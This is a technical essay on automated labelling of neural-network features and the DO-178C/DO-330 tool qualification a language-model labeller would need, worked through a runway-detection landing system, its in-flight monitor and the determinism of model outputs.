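Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test when a feature is active, not what it causes. OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 work gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might prepare the network to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The label "full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests a neuron's label in two ways. In the observational mode, a label is right if the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. The intervention mode also tests whether the neuron carries the concept's influence through the network, by changing the neuron's activation and observing the effect. Even the most confident labels that GPT-4 had written from examples showed little or no causal effect in the intervention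 tests.

Some pipelines label a feature by its effects instead. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a language model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple description. Labeling such a feature by its effects may only require the explainer to identify a simple pattern in the output, while describing the inputs could require it to work out much of what the network had already computed.

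To grade such a label, Paulo and colleagues generate text with and without the intervention. A scorer then estimates how probable the label is after reading each text:

S = average log p(label | text with the intervention) − average log p(label | text without it)

A positive score means that the intervention makes the label easier to guess. Scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength, because a very strong one can make the network repeat the same words, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how much the intervention changes the network's next-token predictions. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test, so a low fuzzing score may sometimes mean only that a feature is easier to describe by its effects.

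### Agents that run experiments

In the basic pipeline, people decide in advance what evidence the explainer will see. OpenAI found that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Agents also choose which experiments to run.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that describes components of language models, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. These components are parts of the network itself, not SAE features. In each round, the agent studies the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests new experiments. One of its tools replaces a component's output with its output on a different text and measures how the network's answer changes, so the agent's descriptions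 can rest on causal evidence.

In one task, the network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The agent tested whether a component responded only to giving by writing a new sentence in which one person in a park talked to another. It used about 14 tool calls per component on average.

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a model that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in one go. The two matched human researchers' descriptions about equally well. An agent that chooses its own experiments may never run the test that would refute its hypothesis. It may also recall a published answer instead of working one out, and Haklay and colleagues found signs of this in at least one task.

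### Models that put a direction into words

An explainer can also work without examples. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert a feature's direction into a language model and train the model to describe it. The model reads a fixed request for a description, and at one layer the program changes its activations h at certain positions:

h′ = h + αnv

Here v is the feature's direction, scaled to length one, n is the average size of the activations at those positions, and α sets the strength of the addition. The later layers then produce the label. Training changes only those layers, so the direction keeps its original meaning where it is added.

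The training data are 12,000 to 48,000 features per SAE, with labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features. Another language model first removes labels that look vague or poorly supported. The trained model can then label a new feature without a corpus or examples.

Meng and colleagues tested it on features it had not seen in training. On a strictly filtered set of 1,000 features, their largest model's labels agreed with the existing labels for 56%. Their smallest model's labels agreed for at most 17%. They caution that agreement does not establish correctness, because the existing labels were also inferred from examples. The trained model could therefore learn a mistake common in those labels, and no one could then trace the mistake to a particular set of examples.

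### Labelling features in images

Automatic labelling began with vision models. Chen traces it to work from 2017, several years before anyone applied it to language models. Paulo and colleagues mention agents that run repeated experiments to label neurons in vision models.

The basic pipeline needs few changes for images. The corpus consists of images, small patches replace tokens, and the explainer must be a model that accepts images. For detection, a scorer would decide whether a feature is active anywhere in a new image. For fuzzing, it would decide whether the outlined patches fit the label. For simulation, it would predict the feature's activation on each patch.

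Images make it harder to identify what the examples have in common. A patch with white threshold stripes also contains dark asphalt, sharp contrast and lines at a certain angle, and a feature might respond to any of these. An explainer that recognises a runway may label the feature "threshold stripes" when it responds to any row of bright bars. Cropping can also hide what the feature responds to, because a patch's activations may depend on parts of the photograph outside it.

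Causal claims may be easier to test in a landing system than in a language model, because the output is a position rather than text. An engineer could set one feature to zero, pass the altered activations through the rest of the network and measure how far the estimated runway edge moves. The measurement needs no scorer, although someone still has to decide whether the movement fits the label.

The scores that Paulo, van der Ben, Meng and their colleagues report all come from language models. An applicant with a runway detector could reuse their methods but would have to measure the labels' accuracy again on images.

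## Which qualification level a feature labeller would need

The level depends on what the applicant does with the labels, so the same labeller could need no qualification in one project and TQL-1 in another. The landing system that Valentin and colleagues described in May 2026 is a useful example because they measured how much a network relies on certain features, then used some of those features to build an in-flight monitor. They used no language model, so any labeller in this system, along with its qualification level, is hypothetical.

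### A landing system with 512 features

The network receives one photograph taken on approach and estimates where the four corners of the runway appear in it. Other software uses these positions and the runway's known dimensions to calculate where the aircraft is. The photograph is often taken from several kilometres away, so the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. An error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

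The network is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers. A small final part, the regression head, converts these lists into coordinates. For each corner, it gives every patch p a weight αₚ and averages the positions cₚ of the patches:

(u, v) = Σ αₚcₚ, where αₚ = softmax(w · zₚ)

Here zₚ is the patch's list of numbers and w is a list learned for that corner. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Valentin and colleagues kept the head small, with only about 1,500 learned numbers, so that recognising a runway would have to happen in the patch lists, which they could then examine.

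The network's training data came from LARDv2, a collection of runway images from the X-Plane flight simulator, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. The median error on test images was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4 because some images with hidden or partly cropped runways produced large errors. Every image had already been cropped around the runway, and at airports with parallel runways a coloured square in the corner indicated which one to find. A real aircraft would have to supply both aids by other means.

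To find features, Valentin and colleagues used K-SVD, an older alternative to the SAE. It looks for a set of directions D and strengths S that together rebuild the patch lists Z:

minimise ‖Z − DS‖², with at most 8 nonzero strengths per patch

The algorithm alternates between choosing directions for each patch and adjusting the directions themselves. It produced 512 features, called atoms, which accounted for more than 90% of the variation in a sample made up mostly of the patches that the head weights most heavily.

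### Content, style and the regression head

Valentin and colleagues wanted to know whether the network relies on the runway scene (content) or on the look of the images, such as haze and colouring (style). All four sources show runway approaches but render them differently, so an atom that responds to runway markings should be active about equally often in each source.

For each atom, the researchers calculated the share of patches in each source on which it was active, then divided the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. Suppose one atom is active on 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of patches, and another on 17%, 1%, 1% and 1%. Both average 5%, but the ratio is 0.14 for the first atom and 1.39 for the second. They classed the half of the atoms with the lowest ratios as content and the other half as style.

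They then estimated how much the head relies on each atom:

score = ‖Wd‖ × average |s|

W contains the head's four learned lists, d is the atom's direction, and s is its strength on a patch. Content atoms made up half of the dictionary but received 81.7% of the total score.

This percentage indicates little about accuracy. Valentin and colleagues also trained the same network from scratch, without pretraining it on general images. Its content share was 79.8%, statistically indistinguishable from the first network's, but its mean error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4.

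The researchers acknowledge that the sorting method can also miss a condition common to all four sources. If all four show mostly clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will be equally active in all of them and will count as content. The researchers directly examined only four atoms of each kind, from what they call a "slightly curated" set, and looked only at the four patches on which each was most active. They left two tests for later work: removing atoms to see what they cause, and retraining the network to see whether the same atoms return.

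A company might add a labeller for this reason. The label "clear blue sky" on a content atom would expose a mistake that the statistic cannot detect.

### A monitor that reads 34 atoms

Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor that decides during flight whether to trust the network's answer. For each image, it averages the patch lists using the head's own weights, decomposes the result into atoms and calculates:

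p = σ(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ)

Here aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure keeps b at or below zero and every βⱼ at or above zero, so the system presumes an image is unusable until enough of the right atoms are active. A penalty on the weights reduced most of them to zero, leaving 34 atoms in one typical setting. If p is low, the system discards the network's answer.

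The monitor's AUROC was 0.96, meaning that it rates a random usable image above a random unusable one 96% of the time. The researchers made the unusable images by cropping the same photographs so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The score therefore shows that the monitor can tell whether the runway is in view, but not that it would notice fog or an unusual airport. About 78% of the 34 selected atoms were content atoms, so roughly seven were style atoms, which are supposed to reflect the look of the images.

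### Four uses of the labels

Suppose the company adds an explainer that writes a label for each of the 512 atoms.

A feature labeller needs no qualification at any software level if an engineer checks every label and the check covers everything the company claims. It also needs no qualification if engineers use the labels only as debugging hints, because the company then claims no credit for them.

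In the second case, nobody checks the labels, and the company uses them only to support the claim that most of the head's weight falls on atoms that respond to runway structure. A wrong label could hide the network's reliance on clear skies but could not change the network. If the company carries out all its other verification as planned, the labeller falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5 at both level A and level C.

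The company might go further and use the labels to justify less testing. Suppose it planned to test the network on every runway at dawn, noon and dusk, with and without haze, but then drops most of these combinations because the labels suggest that lighting has little effect on the network's output. This use falls under criterion 2, which requires TQL-4 at level A and TQL-5 at level C.

The company would find it hard to defend placing the labeller under criterion 3 on the grounds that labelling is just another way to verify the network's behaviour. Pothon writes that criterion 2 applies when the credit extends beyond the data that the tool directly verifies. The labeller examines features, while the tests measure errors in the runway's position. Features may not predict those errors, since the two networks that Valentin and colleagues trained had almost equal content shares but different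 errors.

At level C, criteria 2 and 3 both lead to TQL-5, so dropping the tests would not make qualification more demanding. The authority would still have to accept that the labels make those tests unnecessary. At level A, the company could start with TQL-5 and keep all the tests. Pothon suggests that if certain other checks have never found an error while the tool has been in service, the user may propose raising the tool to TQL-4 and dropping those checks.

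Finally, the labels could determine which atoms the monitor reads. In the study, a statistical fit chose them, but a program could instead select every atom whose label mentions runway edges or markings and write the list into the monitor's configuration file. Pothon puts tools that generate configuration files or parameter data in the same class as code generators, so the pipeline would fall under criterion 1 and need TQL-1 at level A and TQL-3 at level C. If it labelled a clear-sky atom "runway edge", the monitor might rate an image as trustworthy partly because the sky was clear.

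Criterion 1 still seems the better reading if an engineer reads the labels and types the list by hand, because an engineer who relies on the labels would copy the clear-sky atom into the file just as the program did. The company could argue that the labeller's output then never enters the aircraft, and it would have to settle this with the authority.

With the levels taken from the table by Rapita Systems, the four uses compare as follows:

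| Use of the labels | Criterion | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer fully checks every label | None | No qualification | No qualification |
| Unchecked labels support one claim about the network | 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Unchecked labels justify less testing | 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Unchecked labels choose the monitor's atoms | 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-3 |

In the last row, the relevant software level is the monitor's, which may differ from the network's. If only the monitor stops a wrong position from reaching the autopilot, its failure could be more serious than the network's.

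A company might want to use the labels for both the claim and the monitor. DO-330 allows different levels for different functions of a tool, but only if the developer can show that the less rigorously qualified functions cannot affect the others. That would be difficult here because one explainer writes all the labels, so the whole pipeline would probably need the higher level.

The level A column is hypothetical for now. EASA says in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that it will initially accept no machine-learning components at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses data without correct answers attached, it will accept only level D. K-SVD learns its atoms this way, and the monitor needs those atoms on board. A strict reading would therefore limit the monitor to level D, where a criterion 1 tool needs TQL-4.

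The criteria may also change. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending them to tools that manage training data or train models. A labeller does neither, so the proposal may not settle its classification.

### Credit needs an objective

DO-178C has an objective that code conforms to coding standards, which a code checker can satisfy, but it has no objective for establishing that a feature in a neural network means "runway edge". This gap affects the second use most. If the standard doesn't require anyone to establish what a feature means, a labeller that does so doesn't replace a required process, so it needs no qualification and its labels earn no certification credit.

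The company could still submit the labels as background. They would not replace any other evidence, because the FAA's *AC 20-115D* says that an applicant who follows DO-178C should satisfy all the objectives for the software level.

The closest existing objectives are probably those on traceability. At level C and above, DO-178C requires developers to trace low-level requirements, the detailed specification from which programmers write code, to higher-level ones. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, propose treating a trained network as a set of low-level requirements. They consider tracing impossible for a network because people cannot read its weights, so they limit their proposal to level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply.

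A company that tried to fill this gap at level C with labels, by linking each atom to something the system has to do, would face several problems. A label describes when an atom is active, not which weights produce it or whether they produce it correctly. The specification of a landing system would require accurate runway corners but probably wouldn't mention an atom for runway edges. Traceability also requires a reason for every part of the design. In the system by Valentin and colleagues, style atoms account for about 18% of the head's score, and some of the variation belongs to no atom. The company would have to explain both.

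The other two uses of unchecked labels are easier to connect to existing objectives. When a company uses labels to justify less testing, DO-178C already has objectives for the tests that the company wants to drop. But it has no objective under which the labels themselves count as verification, so the company has little basis for saying that they make any test redundant.

DO-178C already has a suitable objective for the monitor. Under the standard, a configuration table or database that is separate from the program is a parameter data item. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), the applicant must verify that such a file meets its requirements, has correct and consistent values, and contains nothing unintended. If the requirements limit the monitor to atoms that respond to runway markings, a wrong label can make the file incorrect, and the objective covers that error.

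Parameter data items work best when they are small. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel point out that the applicant has to verify all the behaviour that results from a parameter data item, which they think is practical for simple sets of parameters but not for a network's weights. A list of 34 atoms and their weights is short enough. But the monitor also needs the dictionary to determine whether an atom is active, and the applicant would have to verify the dictionary's 384 × 512 numbers (nearly 200,000) as well.

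### Where an objective could come from

The most direct source is EASA's concept paper, which defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, and lists support for certification among the reasons for wanting it. Labels could be evidence for an explainability objective, although only faithful labels would count as reliable. The paper is not definitive guidance, but EASA says it may refer to the paper in individual projects, for instance through a Certification Review Item. An applicant who wanted credit for labels today would probably have to agree on the objective with EASA in this way.

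Valentin and colleagues think EASA's guidance already calls for evidence like theirs. They cite provisions that a system should build and monitor its own "situation representation", which they take to mean the network's internal features. But these provisions are in the human factors (HF) part of the guidance, which is largely about how a system works with its users, so EASA could have meant something less specific than the activity of individual atoms.

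Formal rules may eventually provide an objective. EASA's November 2025 proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that a second proposal will connect this general framework to existing aviation regulations. Until then, it is unclear how an explainability objective would fit into the approval of a particular aircraft.

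The draft ED-324 seems a less likely source. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE describe its approach as performance-based and treat machine learning safety as a matter of meeting performance thresholds. A standard built on that principle would be unlikely to require evidence of what individual features mean, although the text could still change before publication.

Any new objective would also need a test for whether an applicant has met it. If it required most of a network's decision to rest on runway structure, the authority would have to define "most", approve a method for measuring it, and say what belongs to runway structure. Valentin and colleagues count horizon lines as content, but a reviewer might object that the horizon is not part of the runway. They list a formal specification of which atoms should be content among the steps still needed for certification.

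### What counts as checking a label

The option in the first row of the table is attractive for a dictionary this small. At five minutes per label, checking the labels for the monitor's 34 atoms would take less than three hours, far less work than qualifying a labeller at TQL-1. Whether this check counts as verification depends on what the engineer looks at.

The simplest method is to show the engineer the label beside the patches that the explainer saw. This shows that the explainer described those patches accurately. The company makes the broader claim that the atom responds to runway edges wherever they appear and to little else.

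The landing system's test set has 47,472 images with 256 patches each, or about 12 million patches. Each patch has up to eight active atoms out of 512, so an atom is active on at most about 190,000 patches on average. Twenty examples are about one in 9,500 of these.

An atom labelled "runway edge" might also be active, more weakly, on the edges of roads. If the engineer sees only the patches that activate it most strongly, and these all show runways, the wrong label will look right, as in the earlier greenhouse example. A second engineer who sees the same patches will agree. Their checks are not independent, even though neither engineer built the labeller, because the same error in choosing examples misled both.

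Pothon warns of a similar problem when one tool checks another and both use the same software library. In labelling, the shared component is the program that chooses the patches. A person who sees only those patches checks the explainer's interpretation of them but does not verify the label.

A better check would use evidence that the explainer did not select. The engineer would need to see patches from the whole range of activation and from all four image sources, as well as patches that fit the label but do not activate the atom, which no search based on activation can find. For some labels, the dataset could help. LARDv2 records where the runway corners are, so a short program could find the patches that contain a runway edge and compare them with the patches that activate the atom. This would not work for a label such as "light haze" unless someone had recorded the haze in each image.

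A label that also claims an effect on the estimated corners would still need the test of switching the atom off.

The company might be able to avoid qualifying the language model for labels that describe only when an atom is active. It could write a conventional program that selects the patches for the check by fixed rules, qualify that program, and have engineers judge the labels against those patches. The program's output would be predictable, and its operational requirements could state exactly which patches it has to include. The explainer would then only suggest labels. However, the company would lose much of the time it had hoped to save, because an engineer who has seen enough to verify a label has usually seen enough to write one.

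Checking the 34 atoms on the monitor's list would reveal any that do not belong there, but not a runway-edge atom that the labeller had mislabelled and left out. If the requirements call for every runway-edge atom to be on the list, someone has to check all 512. If the engineers see only the explainer's own examples, the labels remain unverified and the labeller still falls under criterion 1, which means TQL-3 at level C.

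## What qualification evidence a language model can supply

Qualification is least demanding when a company uses unchecked labels to support one claim about its network, because the labeller then needs only TQL-5. The company does not have to write a separate qualification plan at this level. It can instead describe the tool, its interfaces, the qualification data and everyone's responsibilities in the plan for the airborne software, according to *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), a paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE. That plan should also cover anything else that may affect qualification, such as how the company will ensure that the tool is deterministic. A language model raises more difficulties here than a code checker does.

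### Requirements that someone can test

The operational requirements come first because the company later tests the tool against them. The obvious requirement is that the label is correct, which nobody can test until the company defines "correct".

Feature 2,117, the invented example from earlier, is labeled "white threshold stripes at the near end of a runway" but is also active on greenhouse roofs. The label is correct if it only has to describe the twenty patches that the explainer saw, but wrong if it has to describe every patch on which the feature is active. If it has to describe what the feature does to the estimated runway position, we cannot tell from the patches whether it is correct.

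For the landing system, three operational requirements might read as follows, with invented numbers:

1. For each feature in the project's feature file, the labeller shall output either one label of at most 20 words or the text "no label".
2. For each label, the feature shall be active on at least 90% of the test patches that fit the label, and at least 90% of the test patches on which the feature is active shall fit the label.
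3. If a feature is active on fewer than 50 patches in the corpus, or if its examples have no common pattern, the labeller shall output "no label".

A short script can check the word limit. The 90% requirement needs more definitions, including how strong an activation must be to count and who decides whether a patch fits a label. One engineer might accept a patch with a single worn stripe as "threshold stripes" while another rejects it, so the company would need written rules for such cases. "No common pattern" is as vague as "correct". The company could make it testable by collecting features that several reviewers agreed in advance had no pattern.

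The choice of percentages also matters, because a label can meet a stricter-sounding requirement and still fit mostly inactive patches. Suppose the second requirement instead called for the label to fit 95% of the active patches and exclude 95% of the inactive ones. The test set has about 12 million patches, and an atom is active on at most about 190,000 of them on average. A label could wrongly fit 5% of the inactive patches, or about 600,000, and still pass. The atom would then be active on fewer than a quarter of the patches that fit its label.

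Even at TQL-5, the requirements must suit the credit claimed. The three requirements above would suit a claim about when features are active. A claim that runway markings determine the network's answer would need another requirement about what happens when an engineer switches the feature off.

### Two readings of determinism

The last paragraph of DO-330's section 2.0 covers determinism, and the Forum's paper refers applicants to it for ways to ensure that a tool is deterministic. Under the older DO-178B, companies could qualify only deterministic tools, which it defined as tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. In a research report on development tools from that period, the FAA found that companies did not know how to demonstrate this property. Most applicants admitted they did not usually raise the subject.

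FAA Order 8110.49 interpreted "deterministic" more loosely. A tool whose output varied could still count as deterministic if the applicant could show that every possible variation was correct. The order gives the example of a drawing tool whose output depends partly on the sequence of entries in an internal table, which the user does not control.

On this reading, a labeller could describe a feature as "painted runway edge" on Monday and "white line along the runway" on Tuesday. The company would have to show that both labels, and any others the model might write for that feature, were correct, so it would still need a testable definition of correctness.

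The looser reading did not cover tools that affect the final executable image, the program that runs in the aircraft. Those tools had to give exactly the same output every time. A labeller that chooses the monitor's atoms would probably have to meet the stricter rule, because its output determines what the monitor does in flight. The order interpreted DO-178B, so an applicant working under DO-330 would have to ask the authority which reading applies.

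### Why a model varies at temperature zero

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses among them, and at zero the program always takes the most probable one. At higher temperatures, a company can repeat the random choices by fixing the seed, which is the random number generator's starting number. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed does not prevent differences in the underlying arithmetic, which can change the answer even at temperature zero.

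These differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, the total stays at 1,000, because 1,004 is rounded down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can change which is more probable, and the rest of the label may then differ.

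The order of additions does not change at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. But a hosted service processes requests from several users in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the program splits up long sums. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that the outputs of nearly all hosted models vary mainly because the load on the server varies. A company's labels could therefore depend on how many requests other customers send at the same time.

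The lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. This is called batch-invariant computation. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a commentary on the lab's work, sending one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers with the ordinary kernels and one with the new kernels.

Batch invariance slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 61.5% for the lab's first version and about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, integrated the kernels. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggests this slowdown may be why deterministic inference is largely confined to debugging and verification.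 *CoRun* (2026) reports that controlling the sizes of the calculations while keeping the ordinary optimised kernels gives 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant computation.

The expense would hardly matter for a labeller. A company labels a dictionary once for each version of its network, and no pilot or passenger is waiting for the result. Doubling the cost of labelling would also add little to a certification budget.

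Prefix caching, like batch size, can change a model's answers. A server that uses it stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers could change depending on whether the server used the cache, even when it processed one request at a time. A labelling pipeline sends the same instructions with every feature, so caching them would avoid repeated calculations. The company would have to switch the cache off or show that it does not affect the answers.

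The scorer's output can also vary between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. A scorer that is almost certain a patch fits a label will probably give the same answer on another run, but one close to 50% might not. A label near the pass mark could therefore pass on one run and fail on the next.

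In *ESBMC*, a survey of a program-verification tool, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) call the variability of language models a structural obstacle in safety-critical work. As existing remedies, they list combining several answers and filtering out those that fail a formal check. A company that runs its own copy of a model can also fix the weights, prompt, hardware and software versions, set the temperature to zero, and use batch-invariant kernels. It could then reasonably argue that its model is deterministic, even under the strict reading.

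A repeatable label can still be wrong. If the explainer receives the same twenty patches, none showing a greenhouse, it will produce "white threshold stripes" every time. Repeatability is still useful because it ensures that engineers test the same label that appears in the evidence, and it lets them reproduce an error while they investigate it.

Determinism also guarantees the same output only for identical inputs. The same twenty patches in a different order are a new input, and the model may give them a different label. A code checker that finds a forbidden function call in one file will generally find it in another, because it applies the same written rule to both. A language model has no such rule for "runway edge", so a correct label for one feature is weak evidence that the next label will be correct.

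### When the model changes

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) summarises the three situations DO-330 distinguishes when a company wants to reuse a qualified tool. If the version, operational requirements, environment, supporting data and TQL are all the same, the company does not have to requalify the tool. If only the environment has changed, the company has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the company has to analyse which parts of the earlier evidence are still valid and redo the rest.

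A hosted model may not qualify for reuse. The provider might update it without changing its name, and the company could not then prove which version produced a label. Even TQL-5 requires the company to identify the tool's version and keep an archive. If the provider retires the model, nobody can rerun it to investigate a suspicious label.

The company can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Holloway and Graydon note that DO-330 treats a tool's configuration files as part of its executable program. By that logic, the weights, the explainer's instructions, the SAE and the rules for choosing examples are all part of the tool, so changing one sentence of the instructions would create a new version of the labeller.

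The company would also struggle to limit the requalification. If a vendor changes one rule in a code checker, the developer can trace which functions the change affects and retest those. But retraining a language model may change any of its weights, and nobody can show that the model's ability to describe runway markings has stayed the same. The company would probably have to repeat all the tests of its labels.

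Even a new GPU or serving program could require much of this work. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

Dantas and colleagues recommend qualifying a stable version of a tool with frozen features while research continues on a separate, unqualified version. They report that AbsInt took this approach with its code analyser Astrée, and AdaCore with its compiler GNAT Pro. A company could do the same with a labeller, but it would have to keep the old model running for as long as it needed new labels. It would also have to check newly reported problems with the model against the operational requirements, and researchers may discover many such problems over an aircraft's lifetime.

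### Evidence above TQL-5

A company that uses labels to drop tests on level A or B software needs TQL-4, which requires a description of every function of the tool. A general-purpose language model that writes labels can also translate letters and write poems. The developer would have to show that none of these extra abilities affects the labels, but no one can list them all. A small model trained only to write labels would be easier to describe.

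TQL-4 also covers robustness, meaning how the tool behaves in abnormal conditions. Pothon explains that the requirements should identify ways the tool can fail and define a response to each that prevents wrong output. Conventional code around the explainer could print "no label" when an image is missing, a feature has too few examples or a label is too long.

Examples without a common pattern are harder to handle because the model itself has to detect them. An engineer could test this by giving the explainer twenty random patches as if they belonged to one feature, and counting how often it answers "no label". Another test could mix ten patches of threshold stripes with ten of greenhouses. DO-330 also allows a developer to define a general response to failures without naming each one, but then requires additional tests.

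The requirements at TQL-3 and above concern the program's internal structure. Holloway and Graydon show that TQL-3 requires tests to execute every statement in the source code, TQL-2 adds every decision, and TQL-1 adds a stricter test of the conditions within each decision. A few prompts might execute most of the code that runs a language model, but they would reveal almost nothing about the weights. TQL-3 also requires the developer to trace the source code to detailed requirements, and nobody wrote such requirements for the weights.

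For a labeller, the external components that TQL-2 and TQL-1 cover would include the GPU libraries and the serving software. If the explainer is a hosted model, it would be the largest external component. The developer could not test each function the labeller uses, as TQL-1 requires, because a language model has no list of functions. In practice, a language model therefore seems unable to supply the qualification evidence needed for choosing the monitor's atoms, a use that requires TQL-3 even at level C.

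### Off-the-shelf models and service history

Under DO-330's route for off-the-shelf tools, the vendor verifies the tool against its own part of the operational requirements, and the user validates the completed requirements and the installed tool. A provider of general-purpose language models would have little reason to write operational requirements for labelling runway features. A specialist vendor could write them if it packaged an open-weight model with fixed instructions, an example selector and a set of tests.

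Service history is another possible source of evidence. Pothon writes that airborne software rarely earns credit this way but that tools might have more success. For a labeller, the number of past users is weak evidence by itself, because millions of people may have used the model to write letters without learning anything about how well it labels features. Even researchers who use its labels may never discover that a label is wrong.

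A useful history of the tool would require someone to check its labels and record the errors. A company could start by having engineers fully verify every label. After six projects with 512 features each, it would have results for 3,072 labels from the same frozen tool. The company would still have to argue that the next network's features are similar enough for those results to apply.

### The case for judging a labeller by its output

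The problems with inspecting a language model do not rule out qualification at TQL-5, because in Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the argument at this level is based on the tool's operational requirements, not on its design.

A company could therefore argue that an opaque labeller should face the same test as an opaque commercial code checker. Engineers who label features by hand are also hard to inspect. Rejecting a labeller that makes fewer mistakes than they do on the same features would make the evidence worse.

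This argument seems right about the wording of the standard, but accepting it means relying far more on the tests. When testing a code checker, a few well-chosen files can represent a class of similar files. Nobody knows how to divide features into classes that a language model will treat alike, so the company would have to test many randomly chosen labels to estimate how often the others are wrong.

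### How many labels to check

Suppose a share p of the labels is wrong and an engineer checks n labels drawn at random from a large dictionary. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean sample is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, the results are:

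| Labels checked, none wrong | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong labels this would allow | Time at five minutes per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 8.4% | about 1,380 | 3 hours |
| 299 | 1% | about 164 | 25 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 16 | 250 hours |

Since a sample is only a spot check, the labeller would still need qualification. A clean sample would be evidence that the labeller meets a requirement such as "no more than 1% of labels shall be wrong". DO-330 sets no acceptable error rate, so the company would have to persuade the authority that its argument still holds with 164 wrong labels. One possible benchmark is the error rate of engineers labelling the same features by hand.

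To pass reliably, a labeller needs an error rate well below the 1% bound. If 0.5% of its labels are wrong, it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 labels without an error. The company could instead allow one error, which takes 473 labels for the same bound. It has to set the sample size and the number of errors allowed in advance, because if it adjusts the prompt and draws a new sample after each failure, a labeller whose error rate stays at 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

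The calculation also assumes that the engineers catch every wrong label they see. If they miss one in five, they need 373 clean labels instead of 299. If they look only at the patches that the explainer saw, they may miss the greenhouse problem every time, however many labels they check.

The sample must come from the features that the safety argument uses. If the argument rests on 160 of the 16,384 features, all 160 labels could be wrong while the error rate for the whole dictionary stayed below 1%. The company should check all 160 labels, since there are so few.

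The features used in the argument may also have less accurate labels than the rest of the dictionary. Suppose 100 features respond to runway edges and the explainer labels all of them correctly, but it mislabels 1% of the other features, and one in ten of those wrong labels is "runway edge". The company would then find about 116 features with that label, and 16 of them (14%) would be mislabelled, even though the error rate across the dictionary is only about 1%.

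If the company claims that runway features account for most of the network's decision, one wrong label on an influential feature can affect that claim more than a hundred wrong labels on features the network barely uses. The company could therefore sample features with probability proportional to their influence. If it checked the labels on 299 draws and found none wrong, it could say with 95% confidence that features with wrong labels account for less than 1% of the total influence.

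The result does not apply to labels written by a new version of the explainer, because the new version may mislabel different features and make mistakes more or less often. It also does not apply to labels written after a change to the prompt, the SAE or the network under study. The old version's labels do not change when its provider retires it, so the sample remains valid for them as long as the network and its features stay the same. If the company retrains its runway detector, it needs new features, new labels and another 299 checks.

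## How often automated labels are wrong

A labeller can reliably pass a check of 299 labels only if far fewer than 1% of its labels are wrong. Published studies have found much higher error rates, although they count errors in different ways. Several tested neurons or larger components instead of SAE features. The most useful studies compare labels with something outside the scoring pipeline, such as new test sentences, functions whose purpose is known, experts' published explanations, or a person's reading of the examples.

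### Confident labels for GPT-2's neurons

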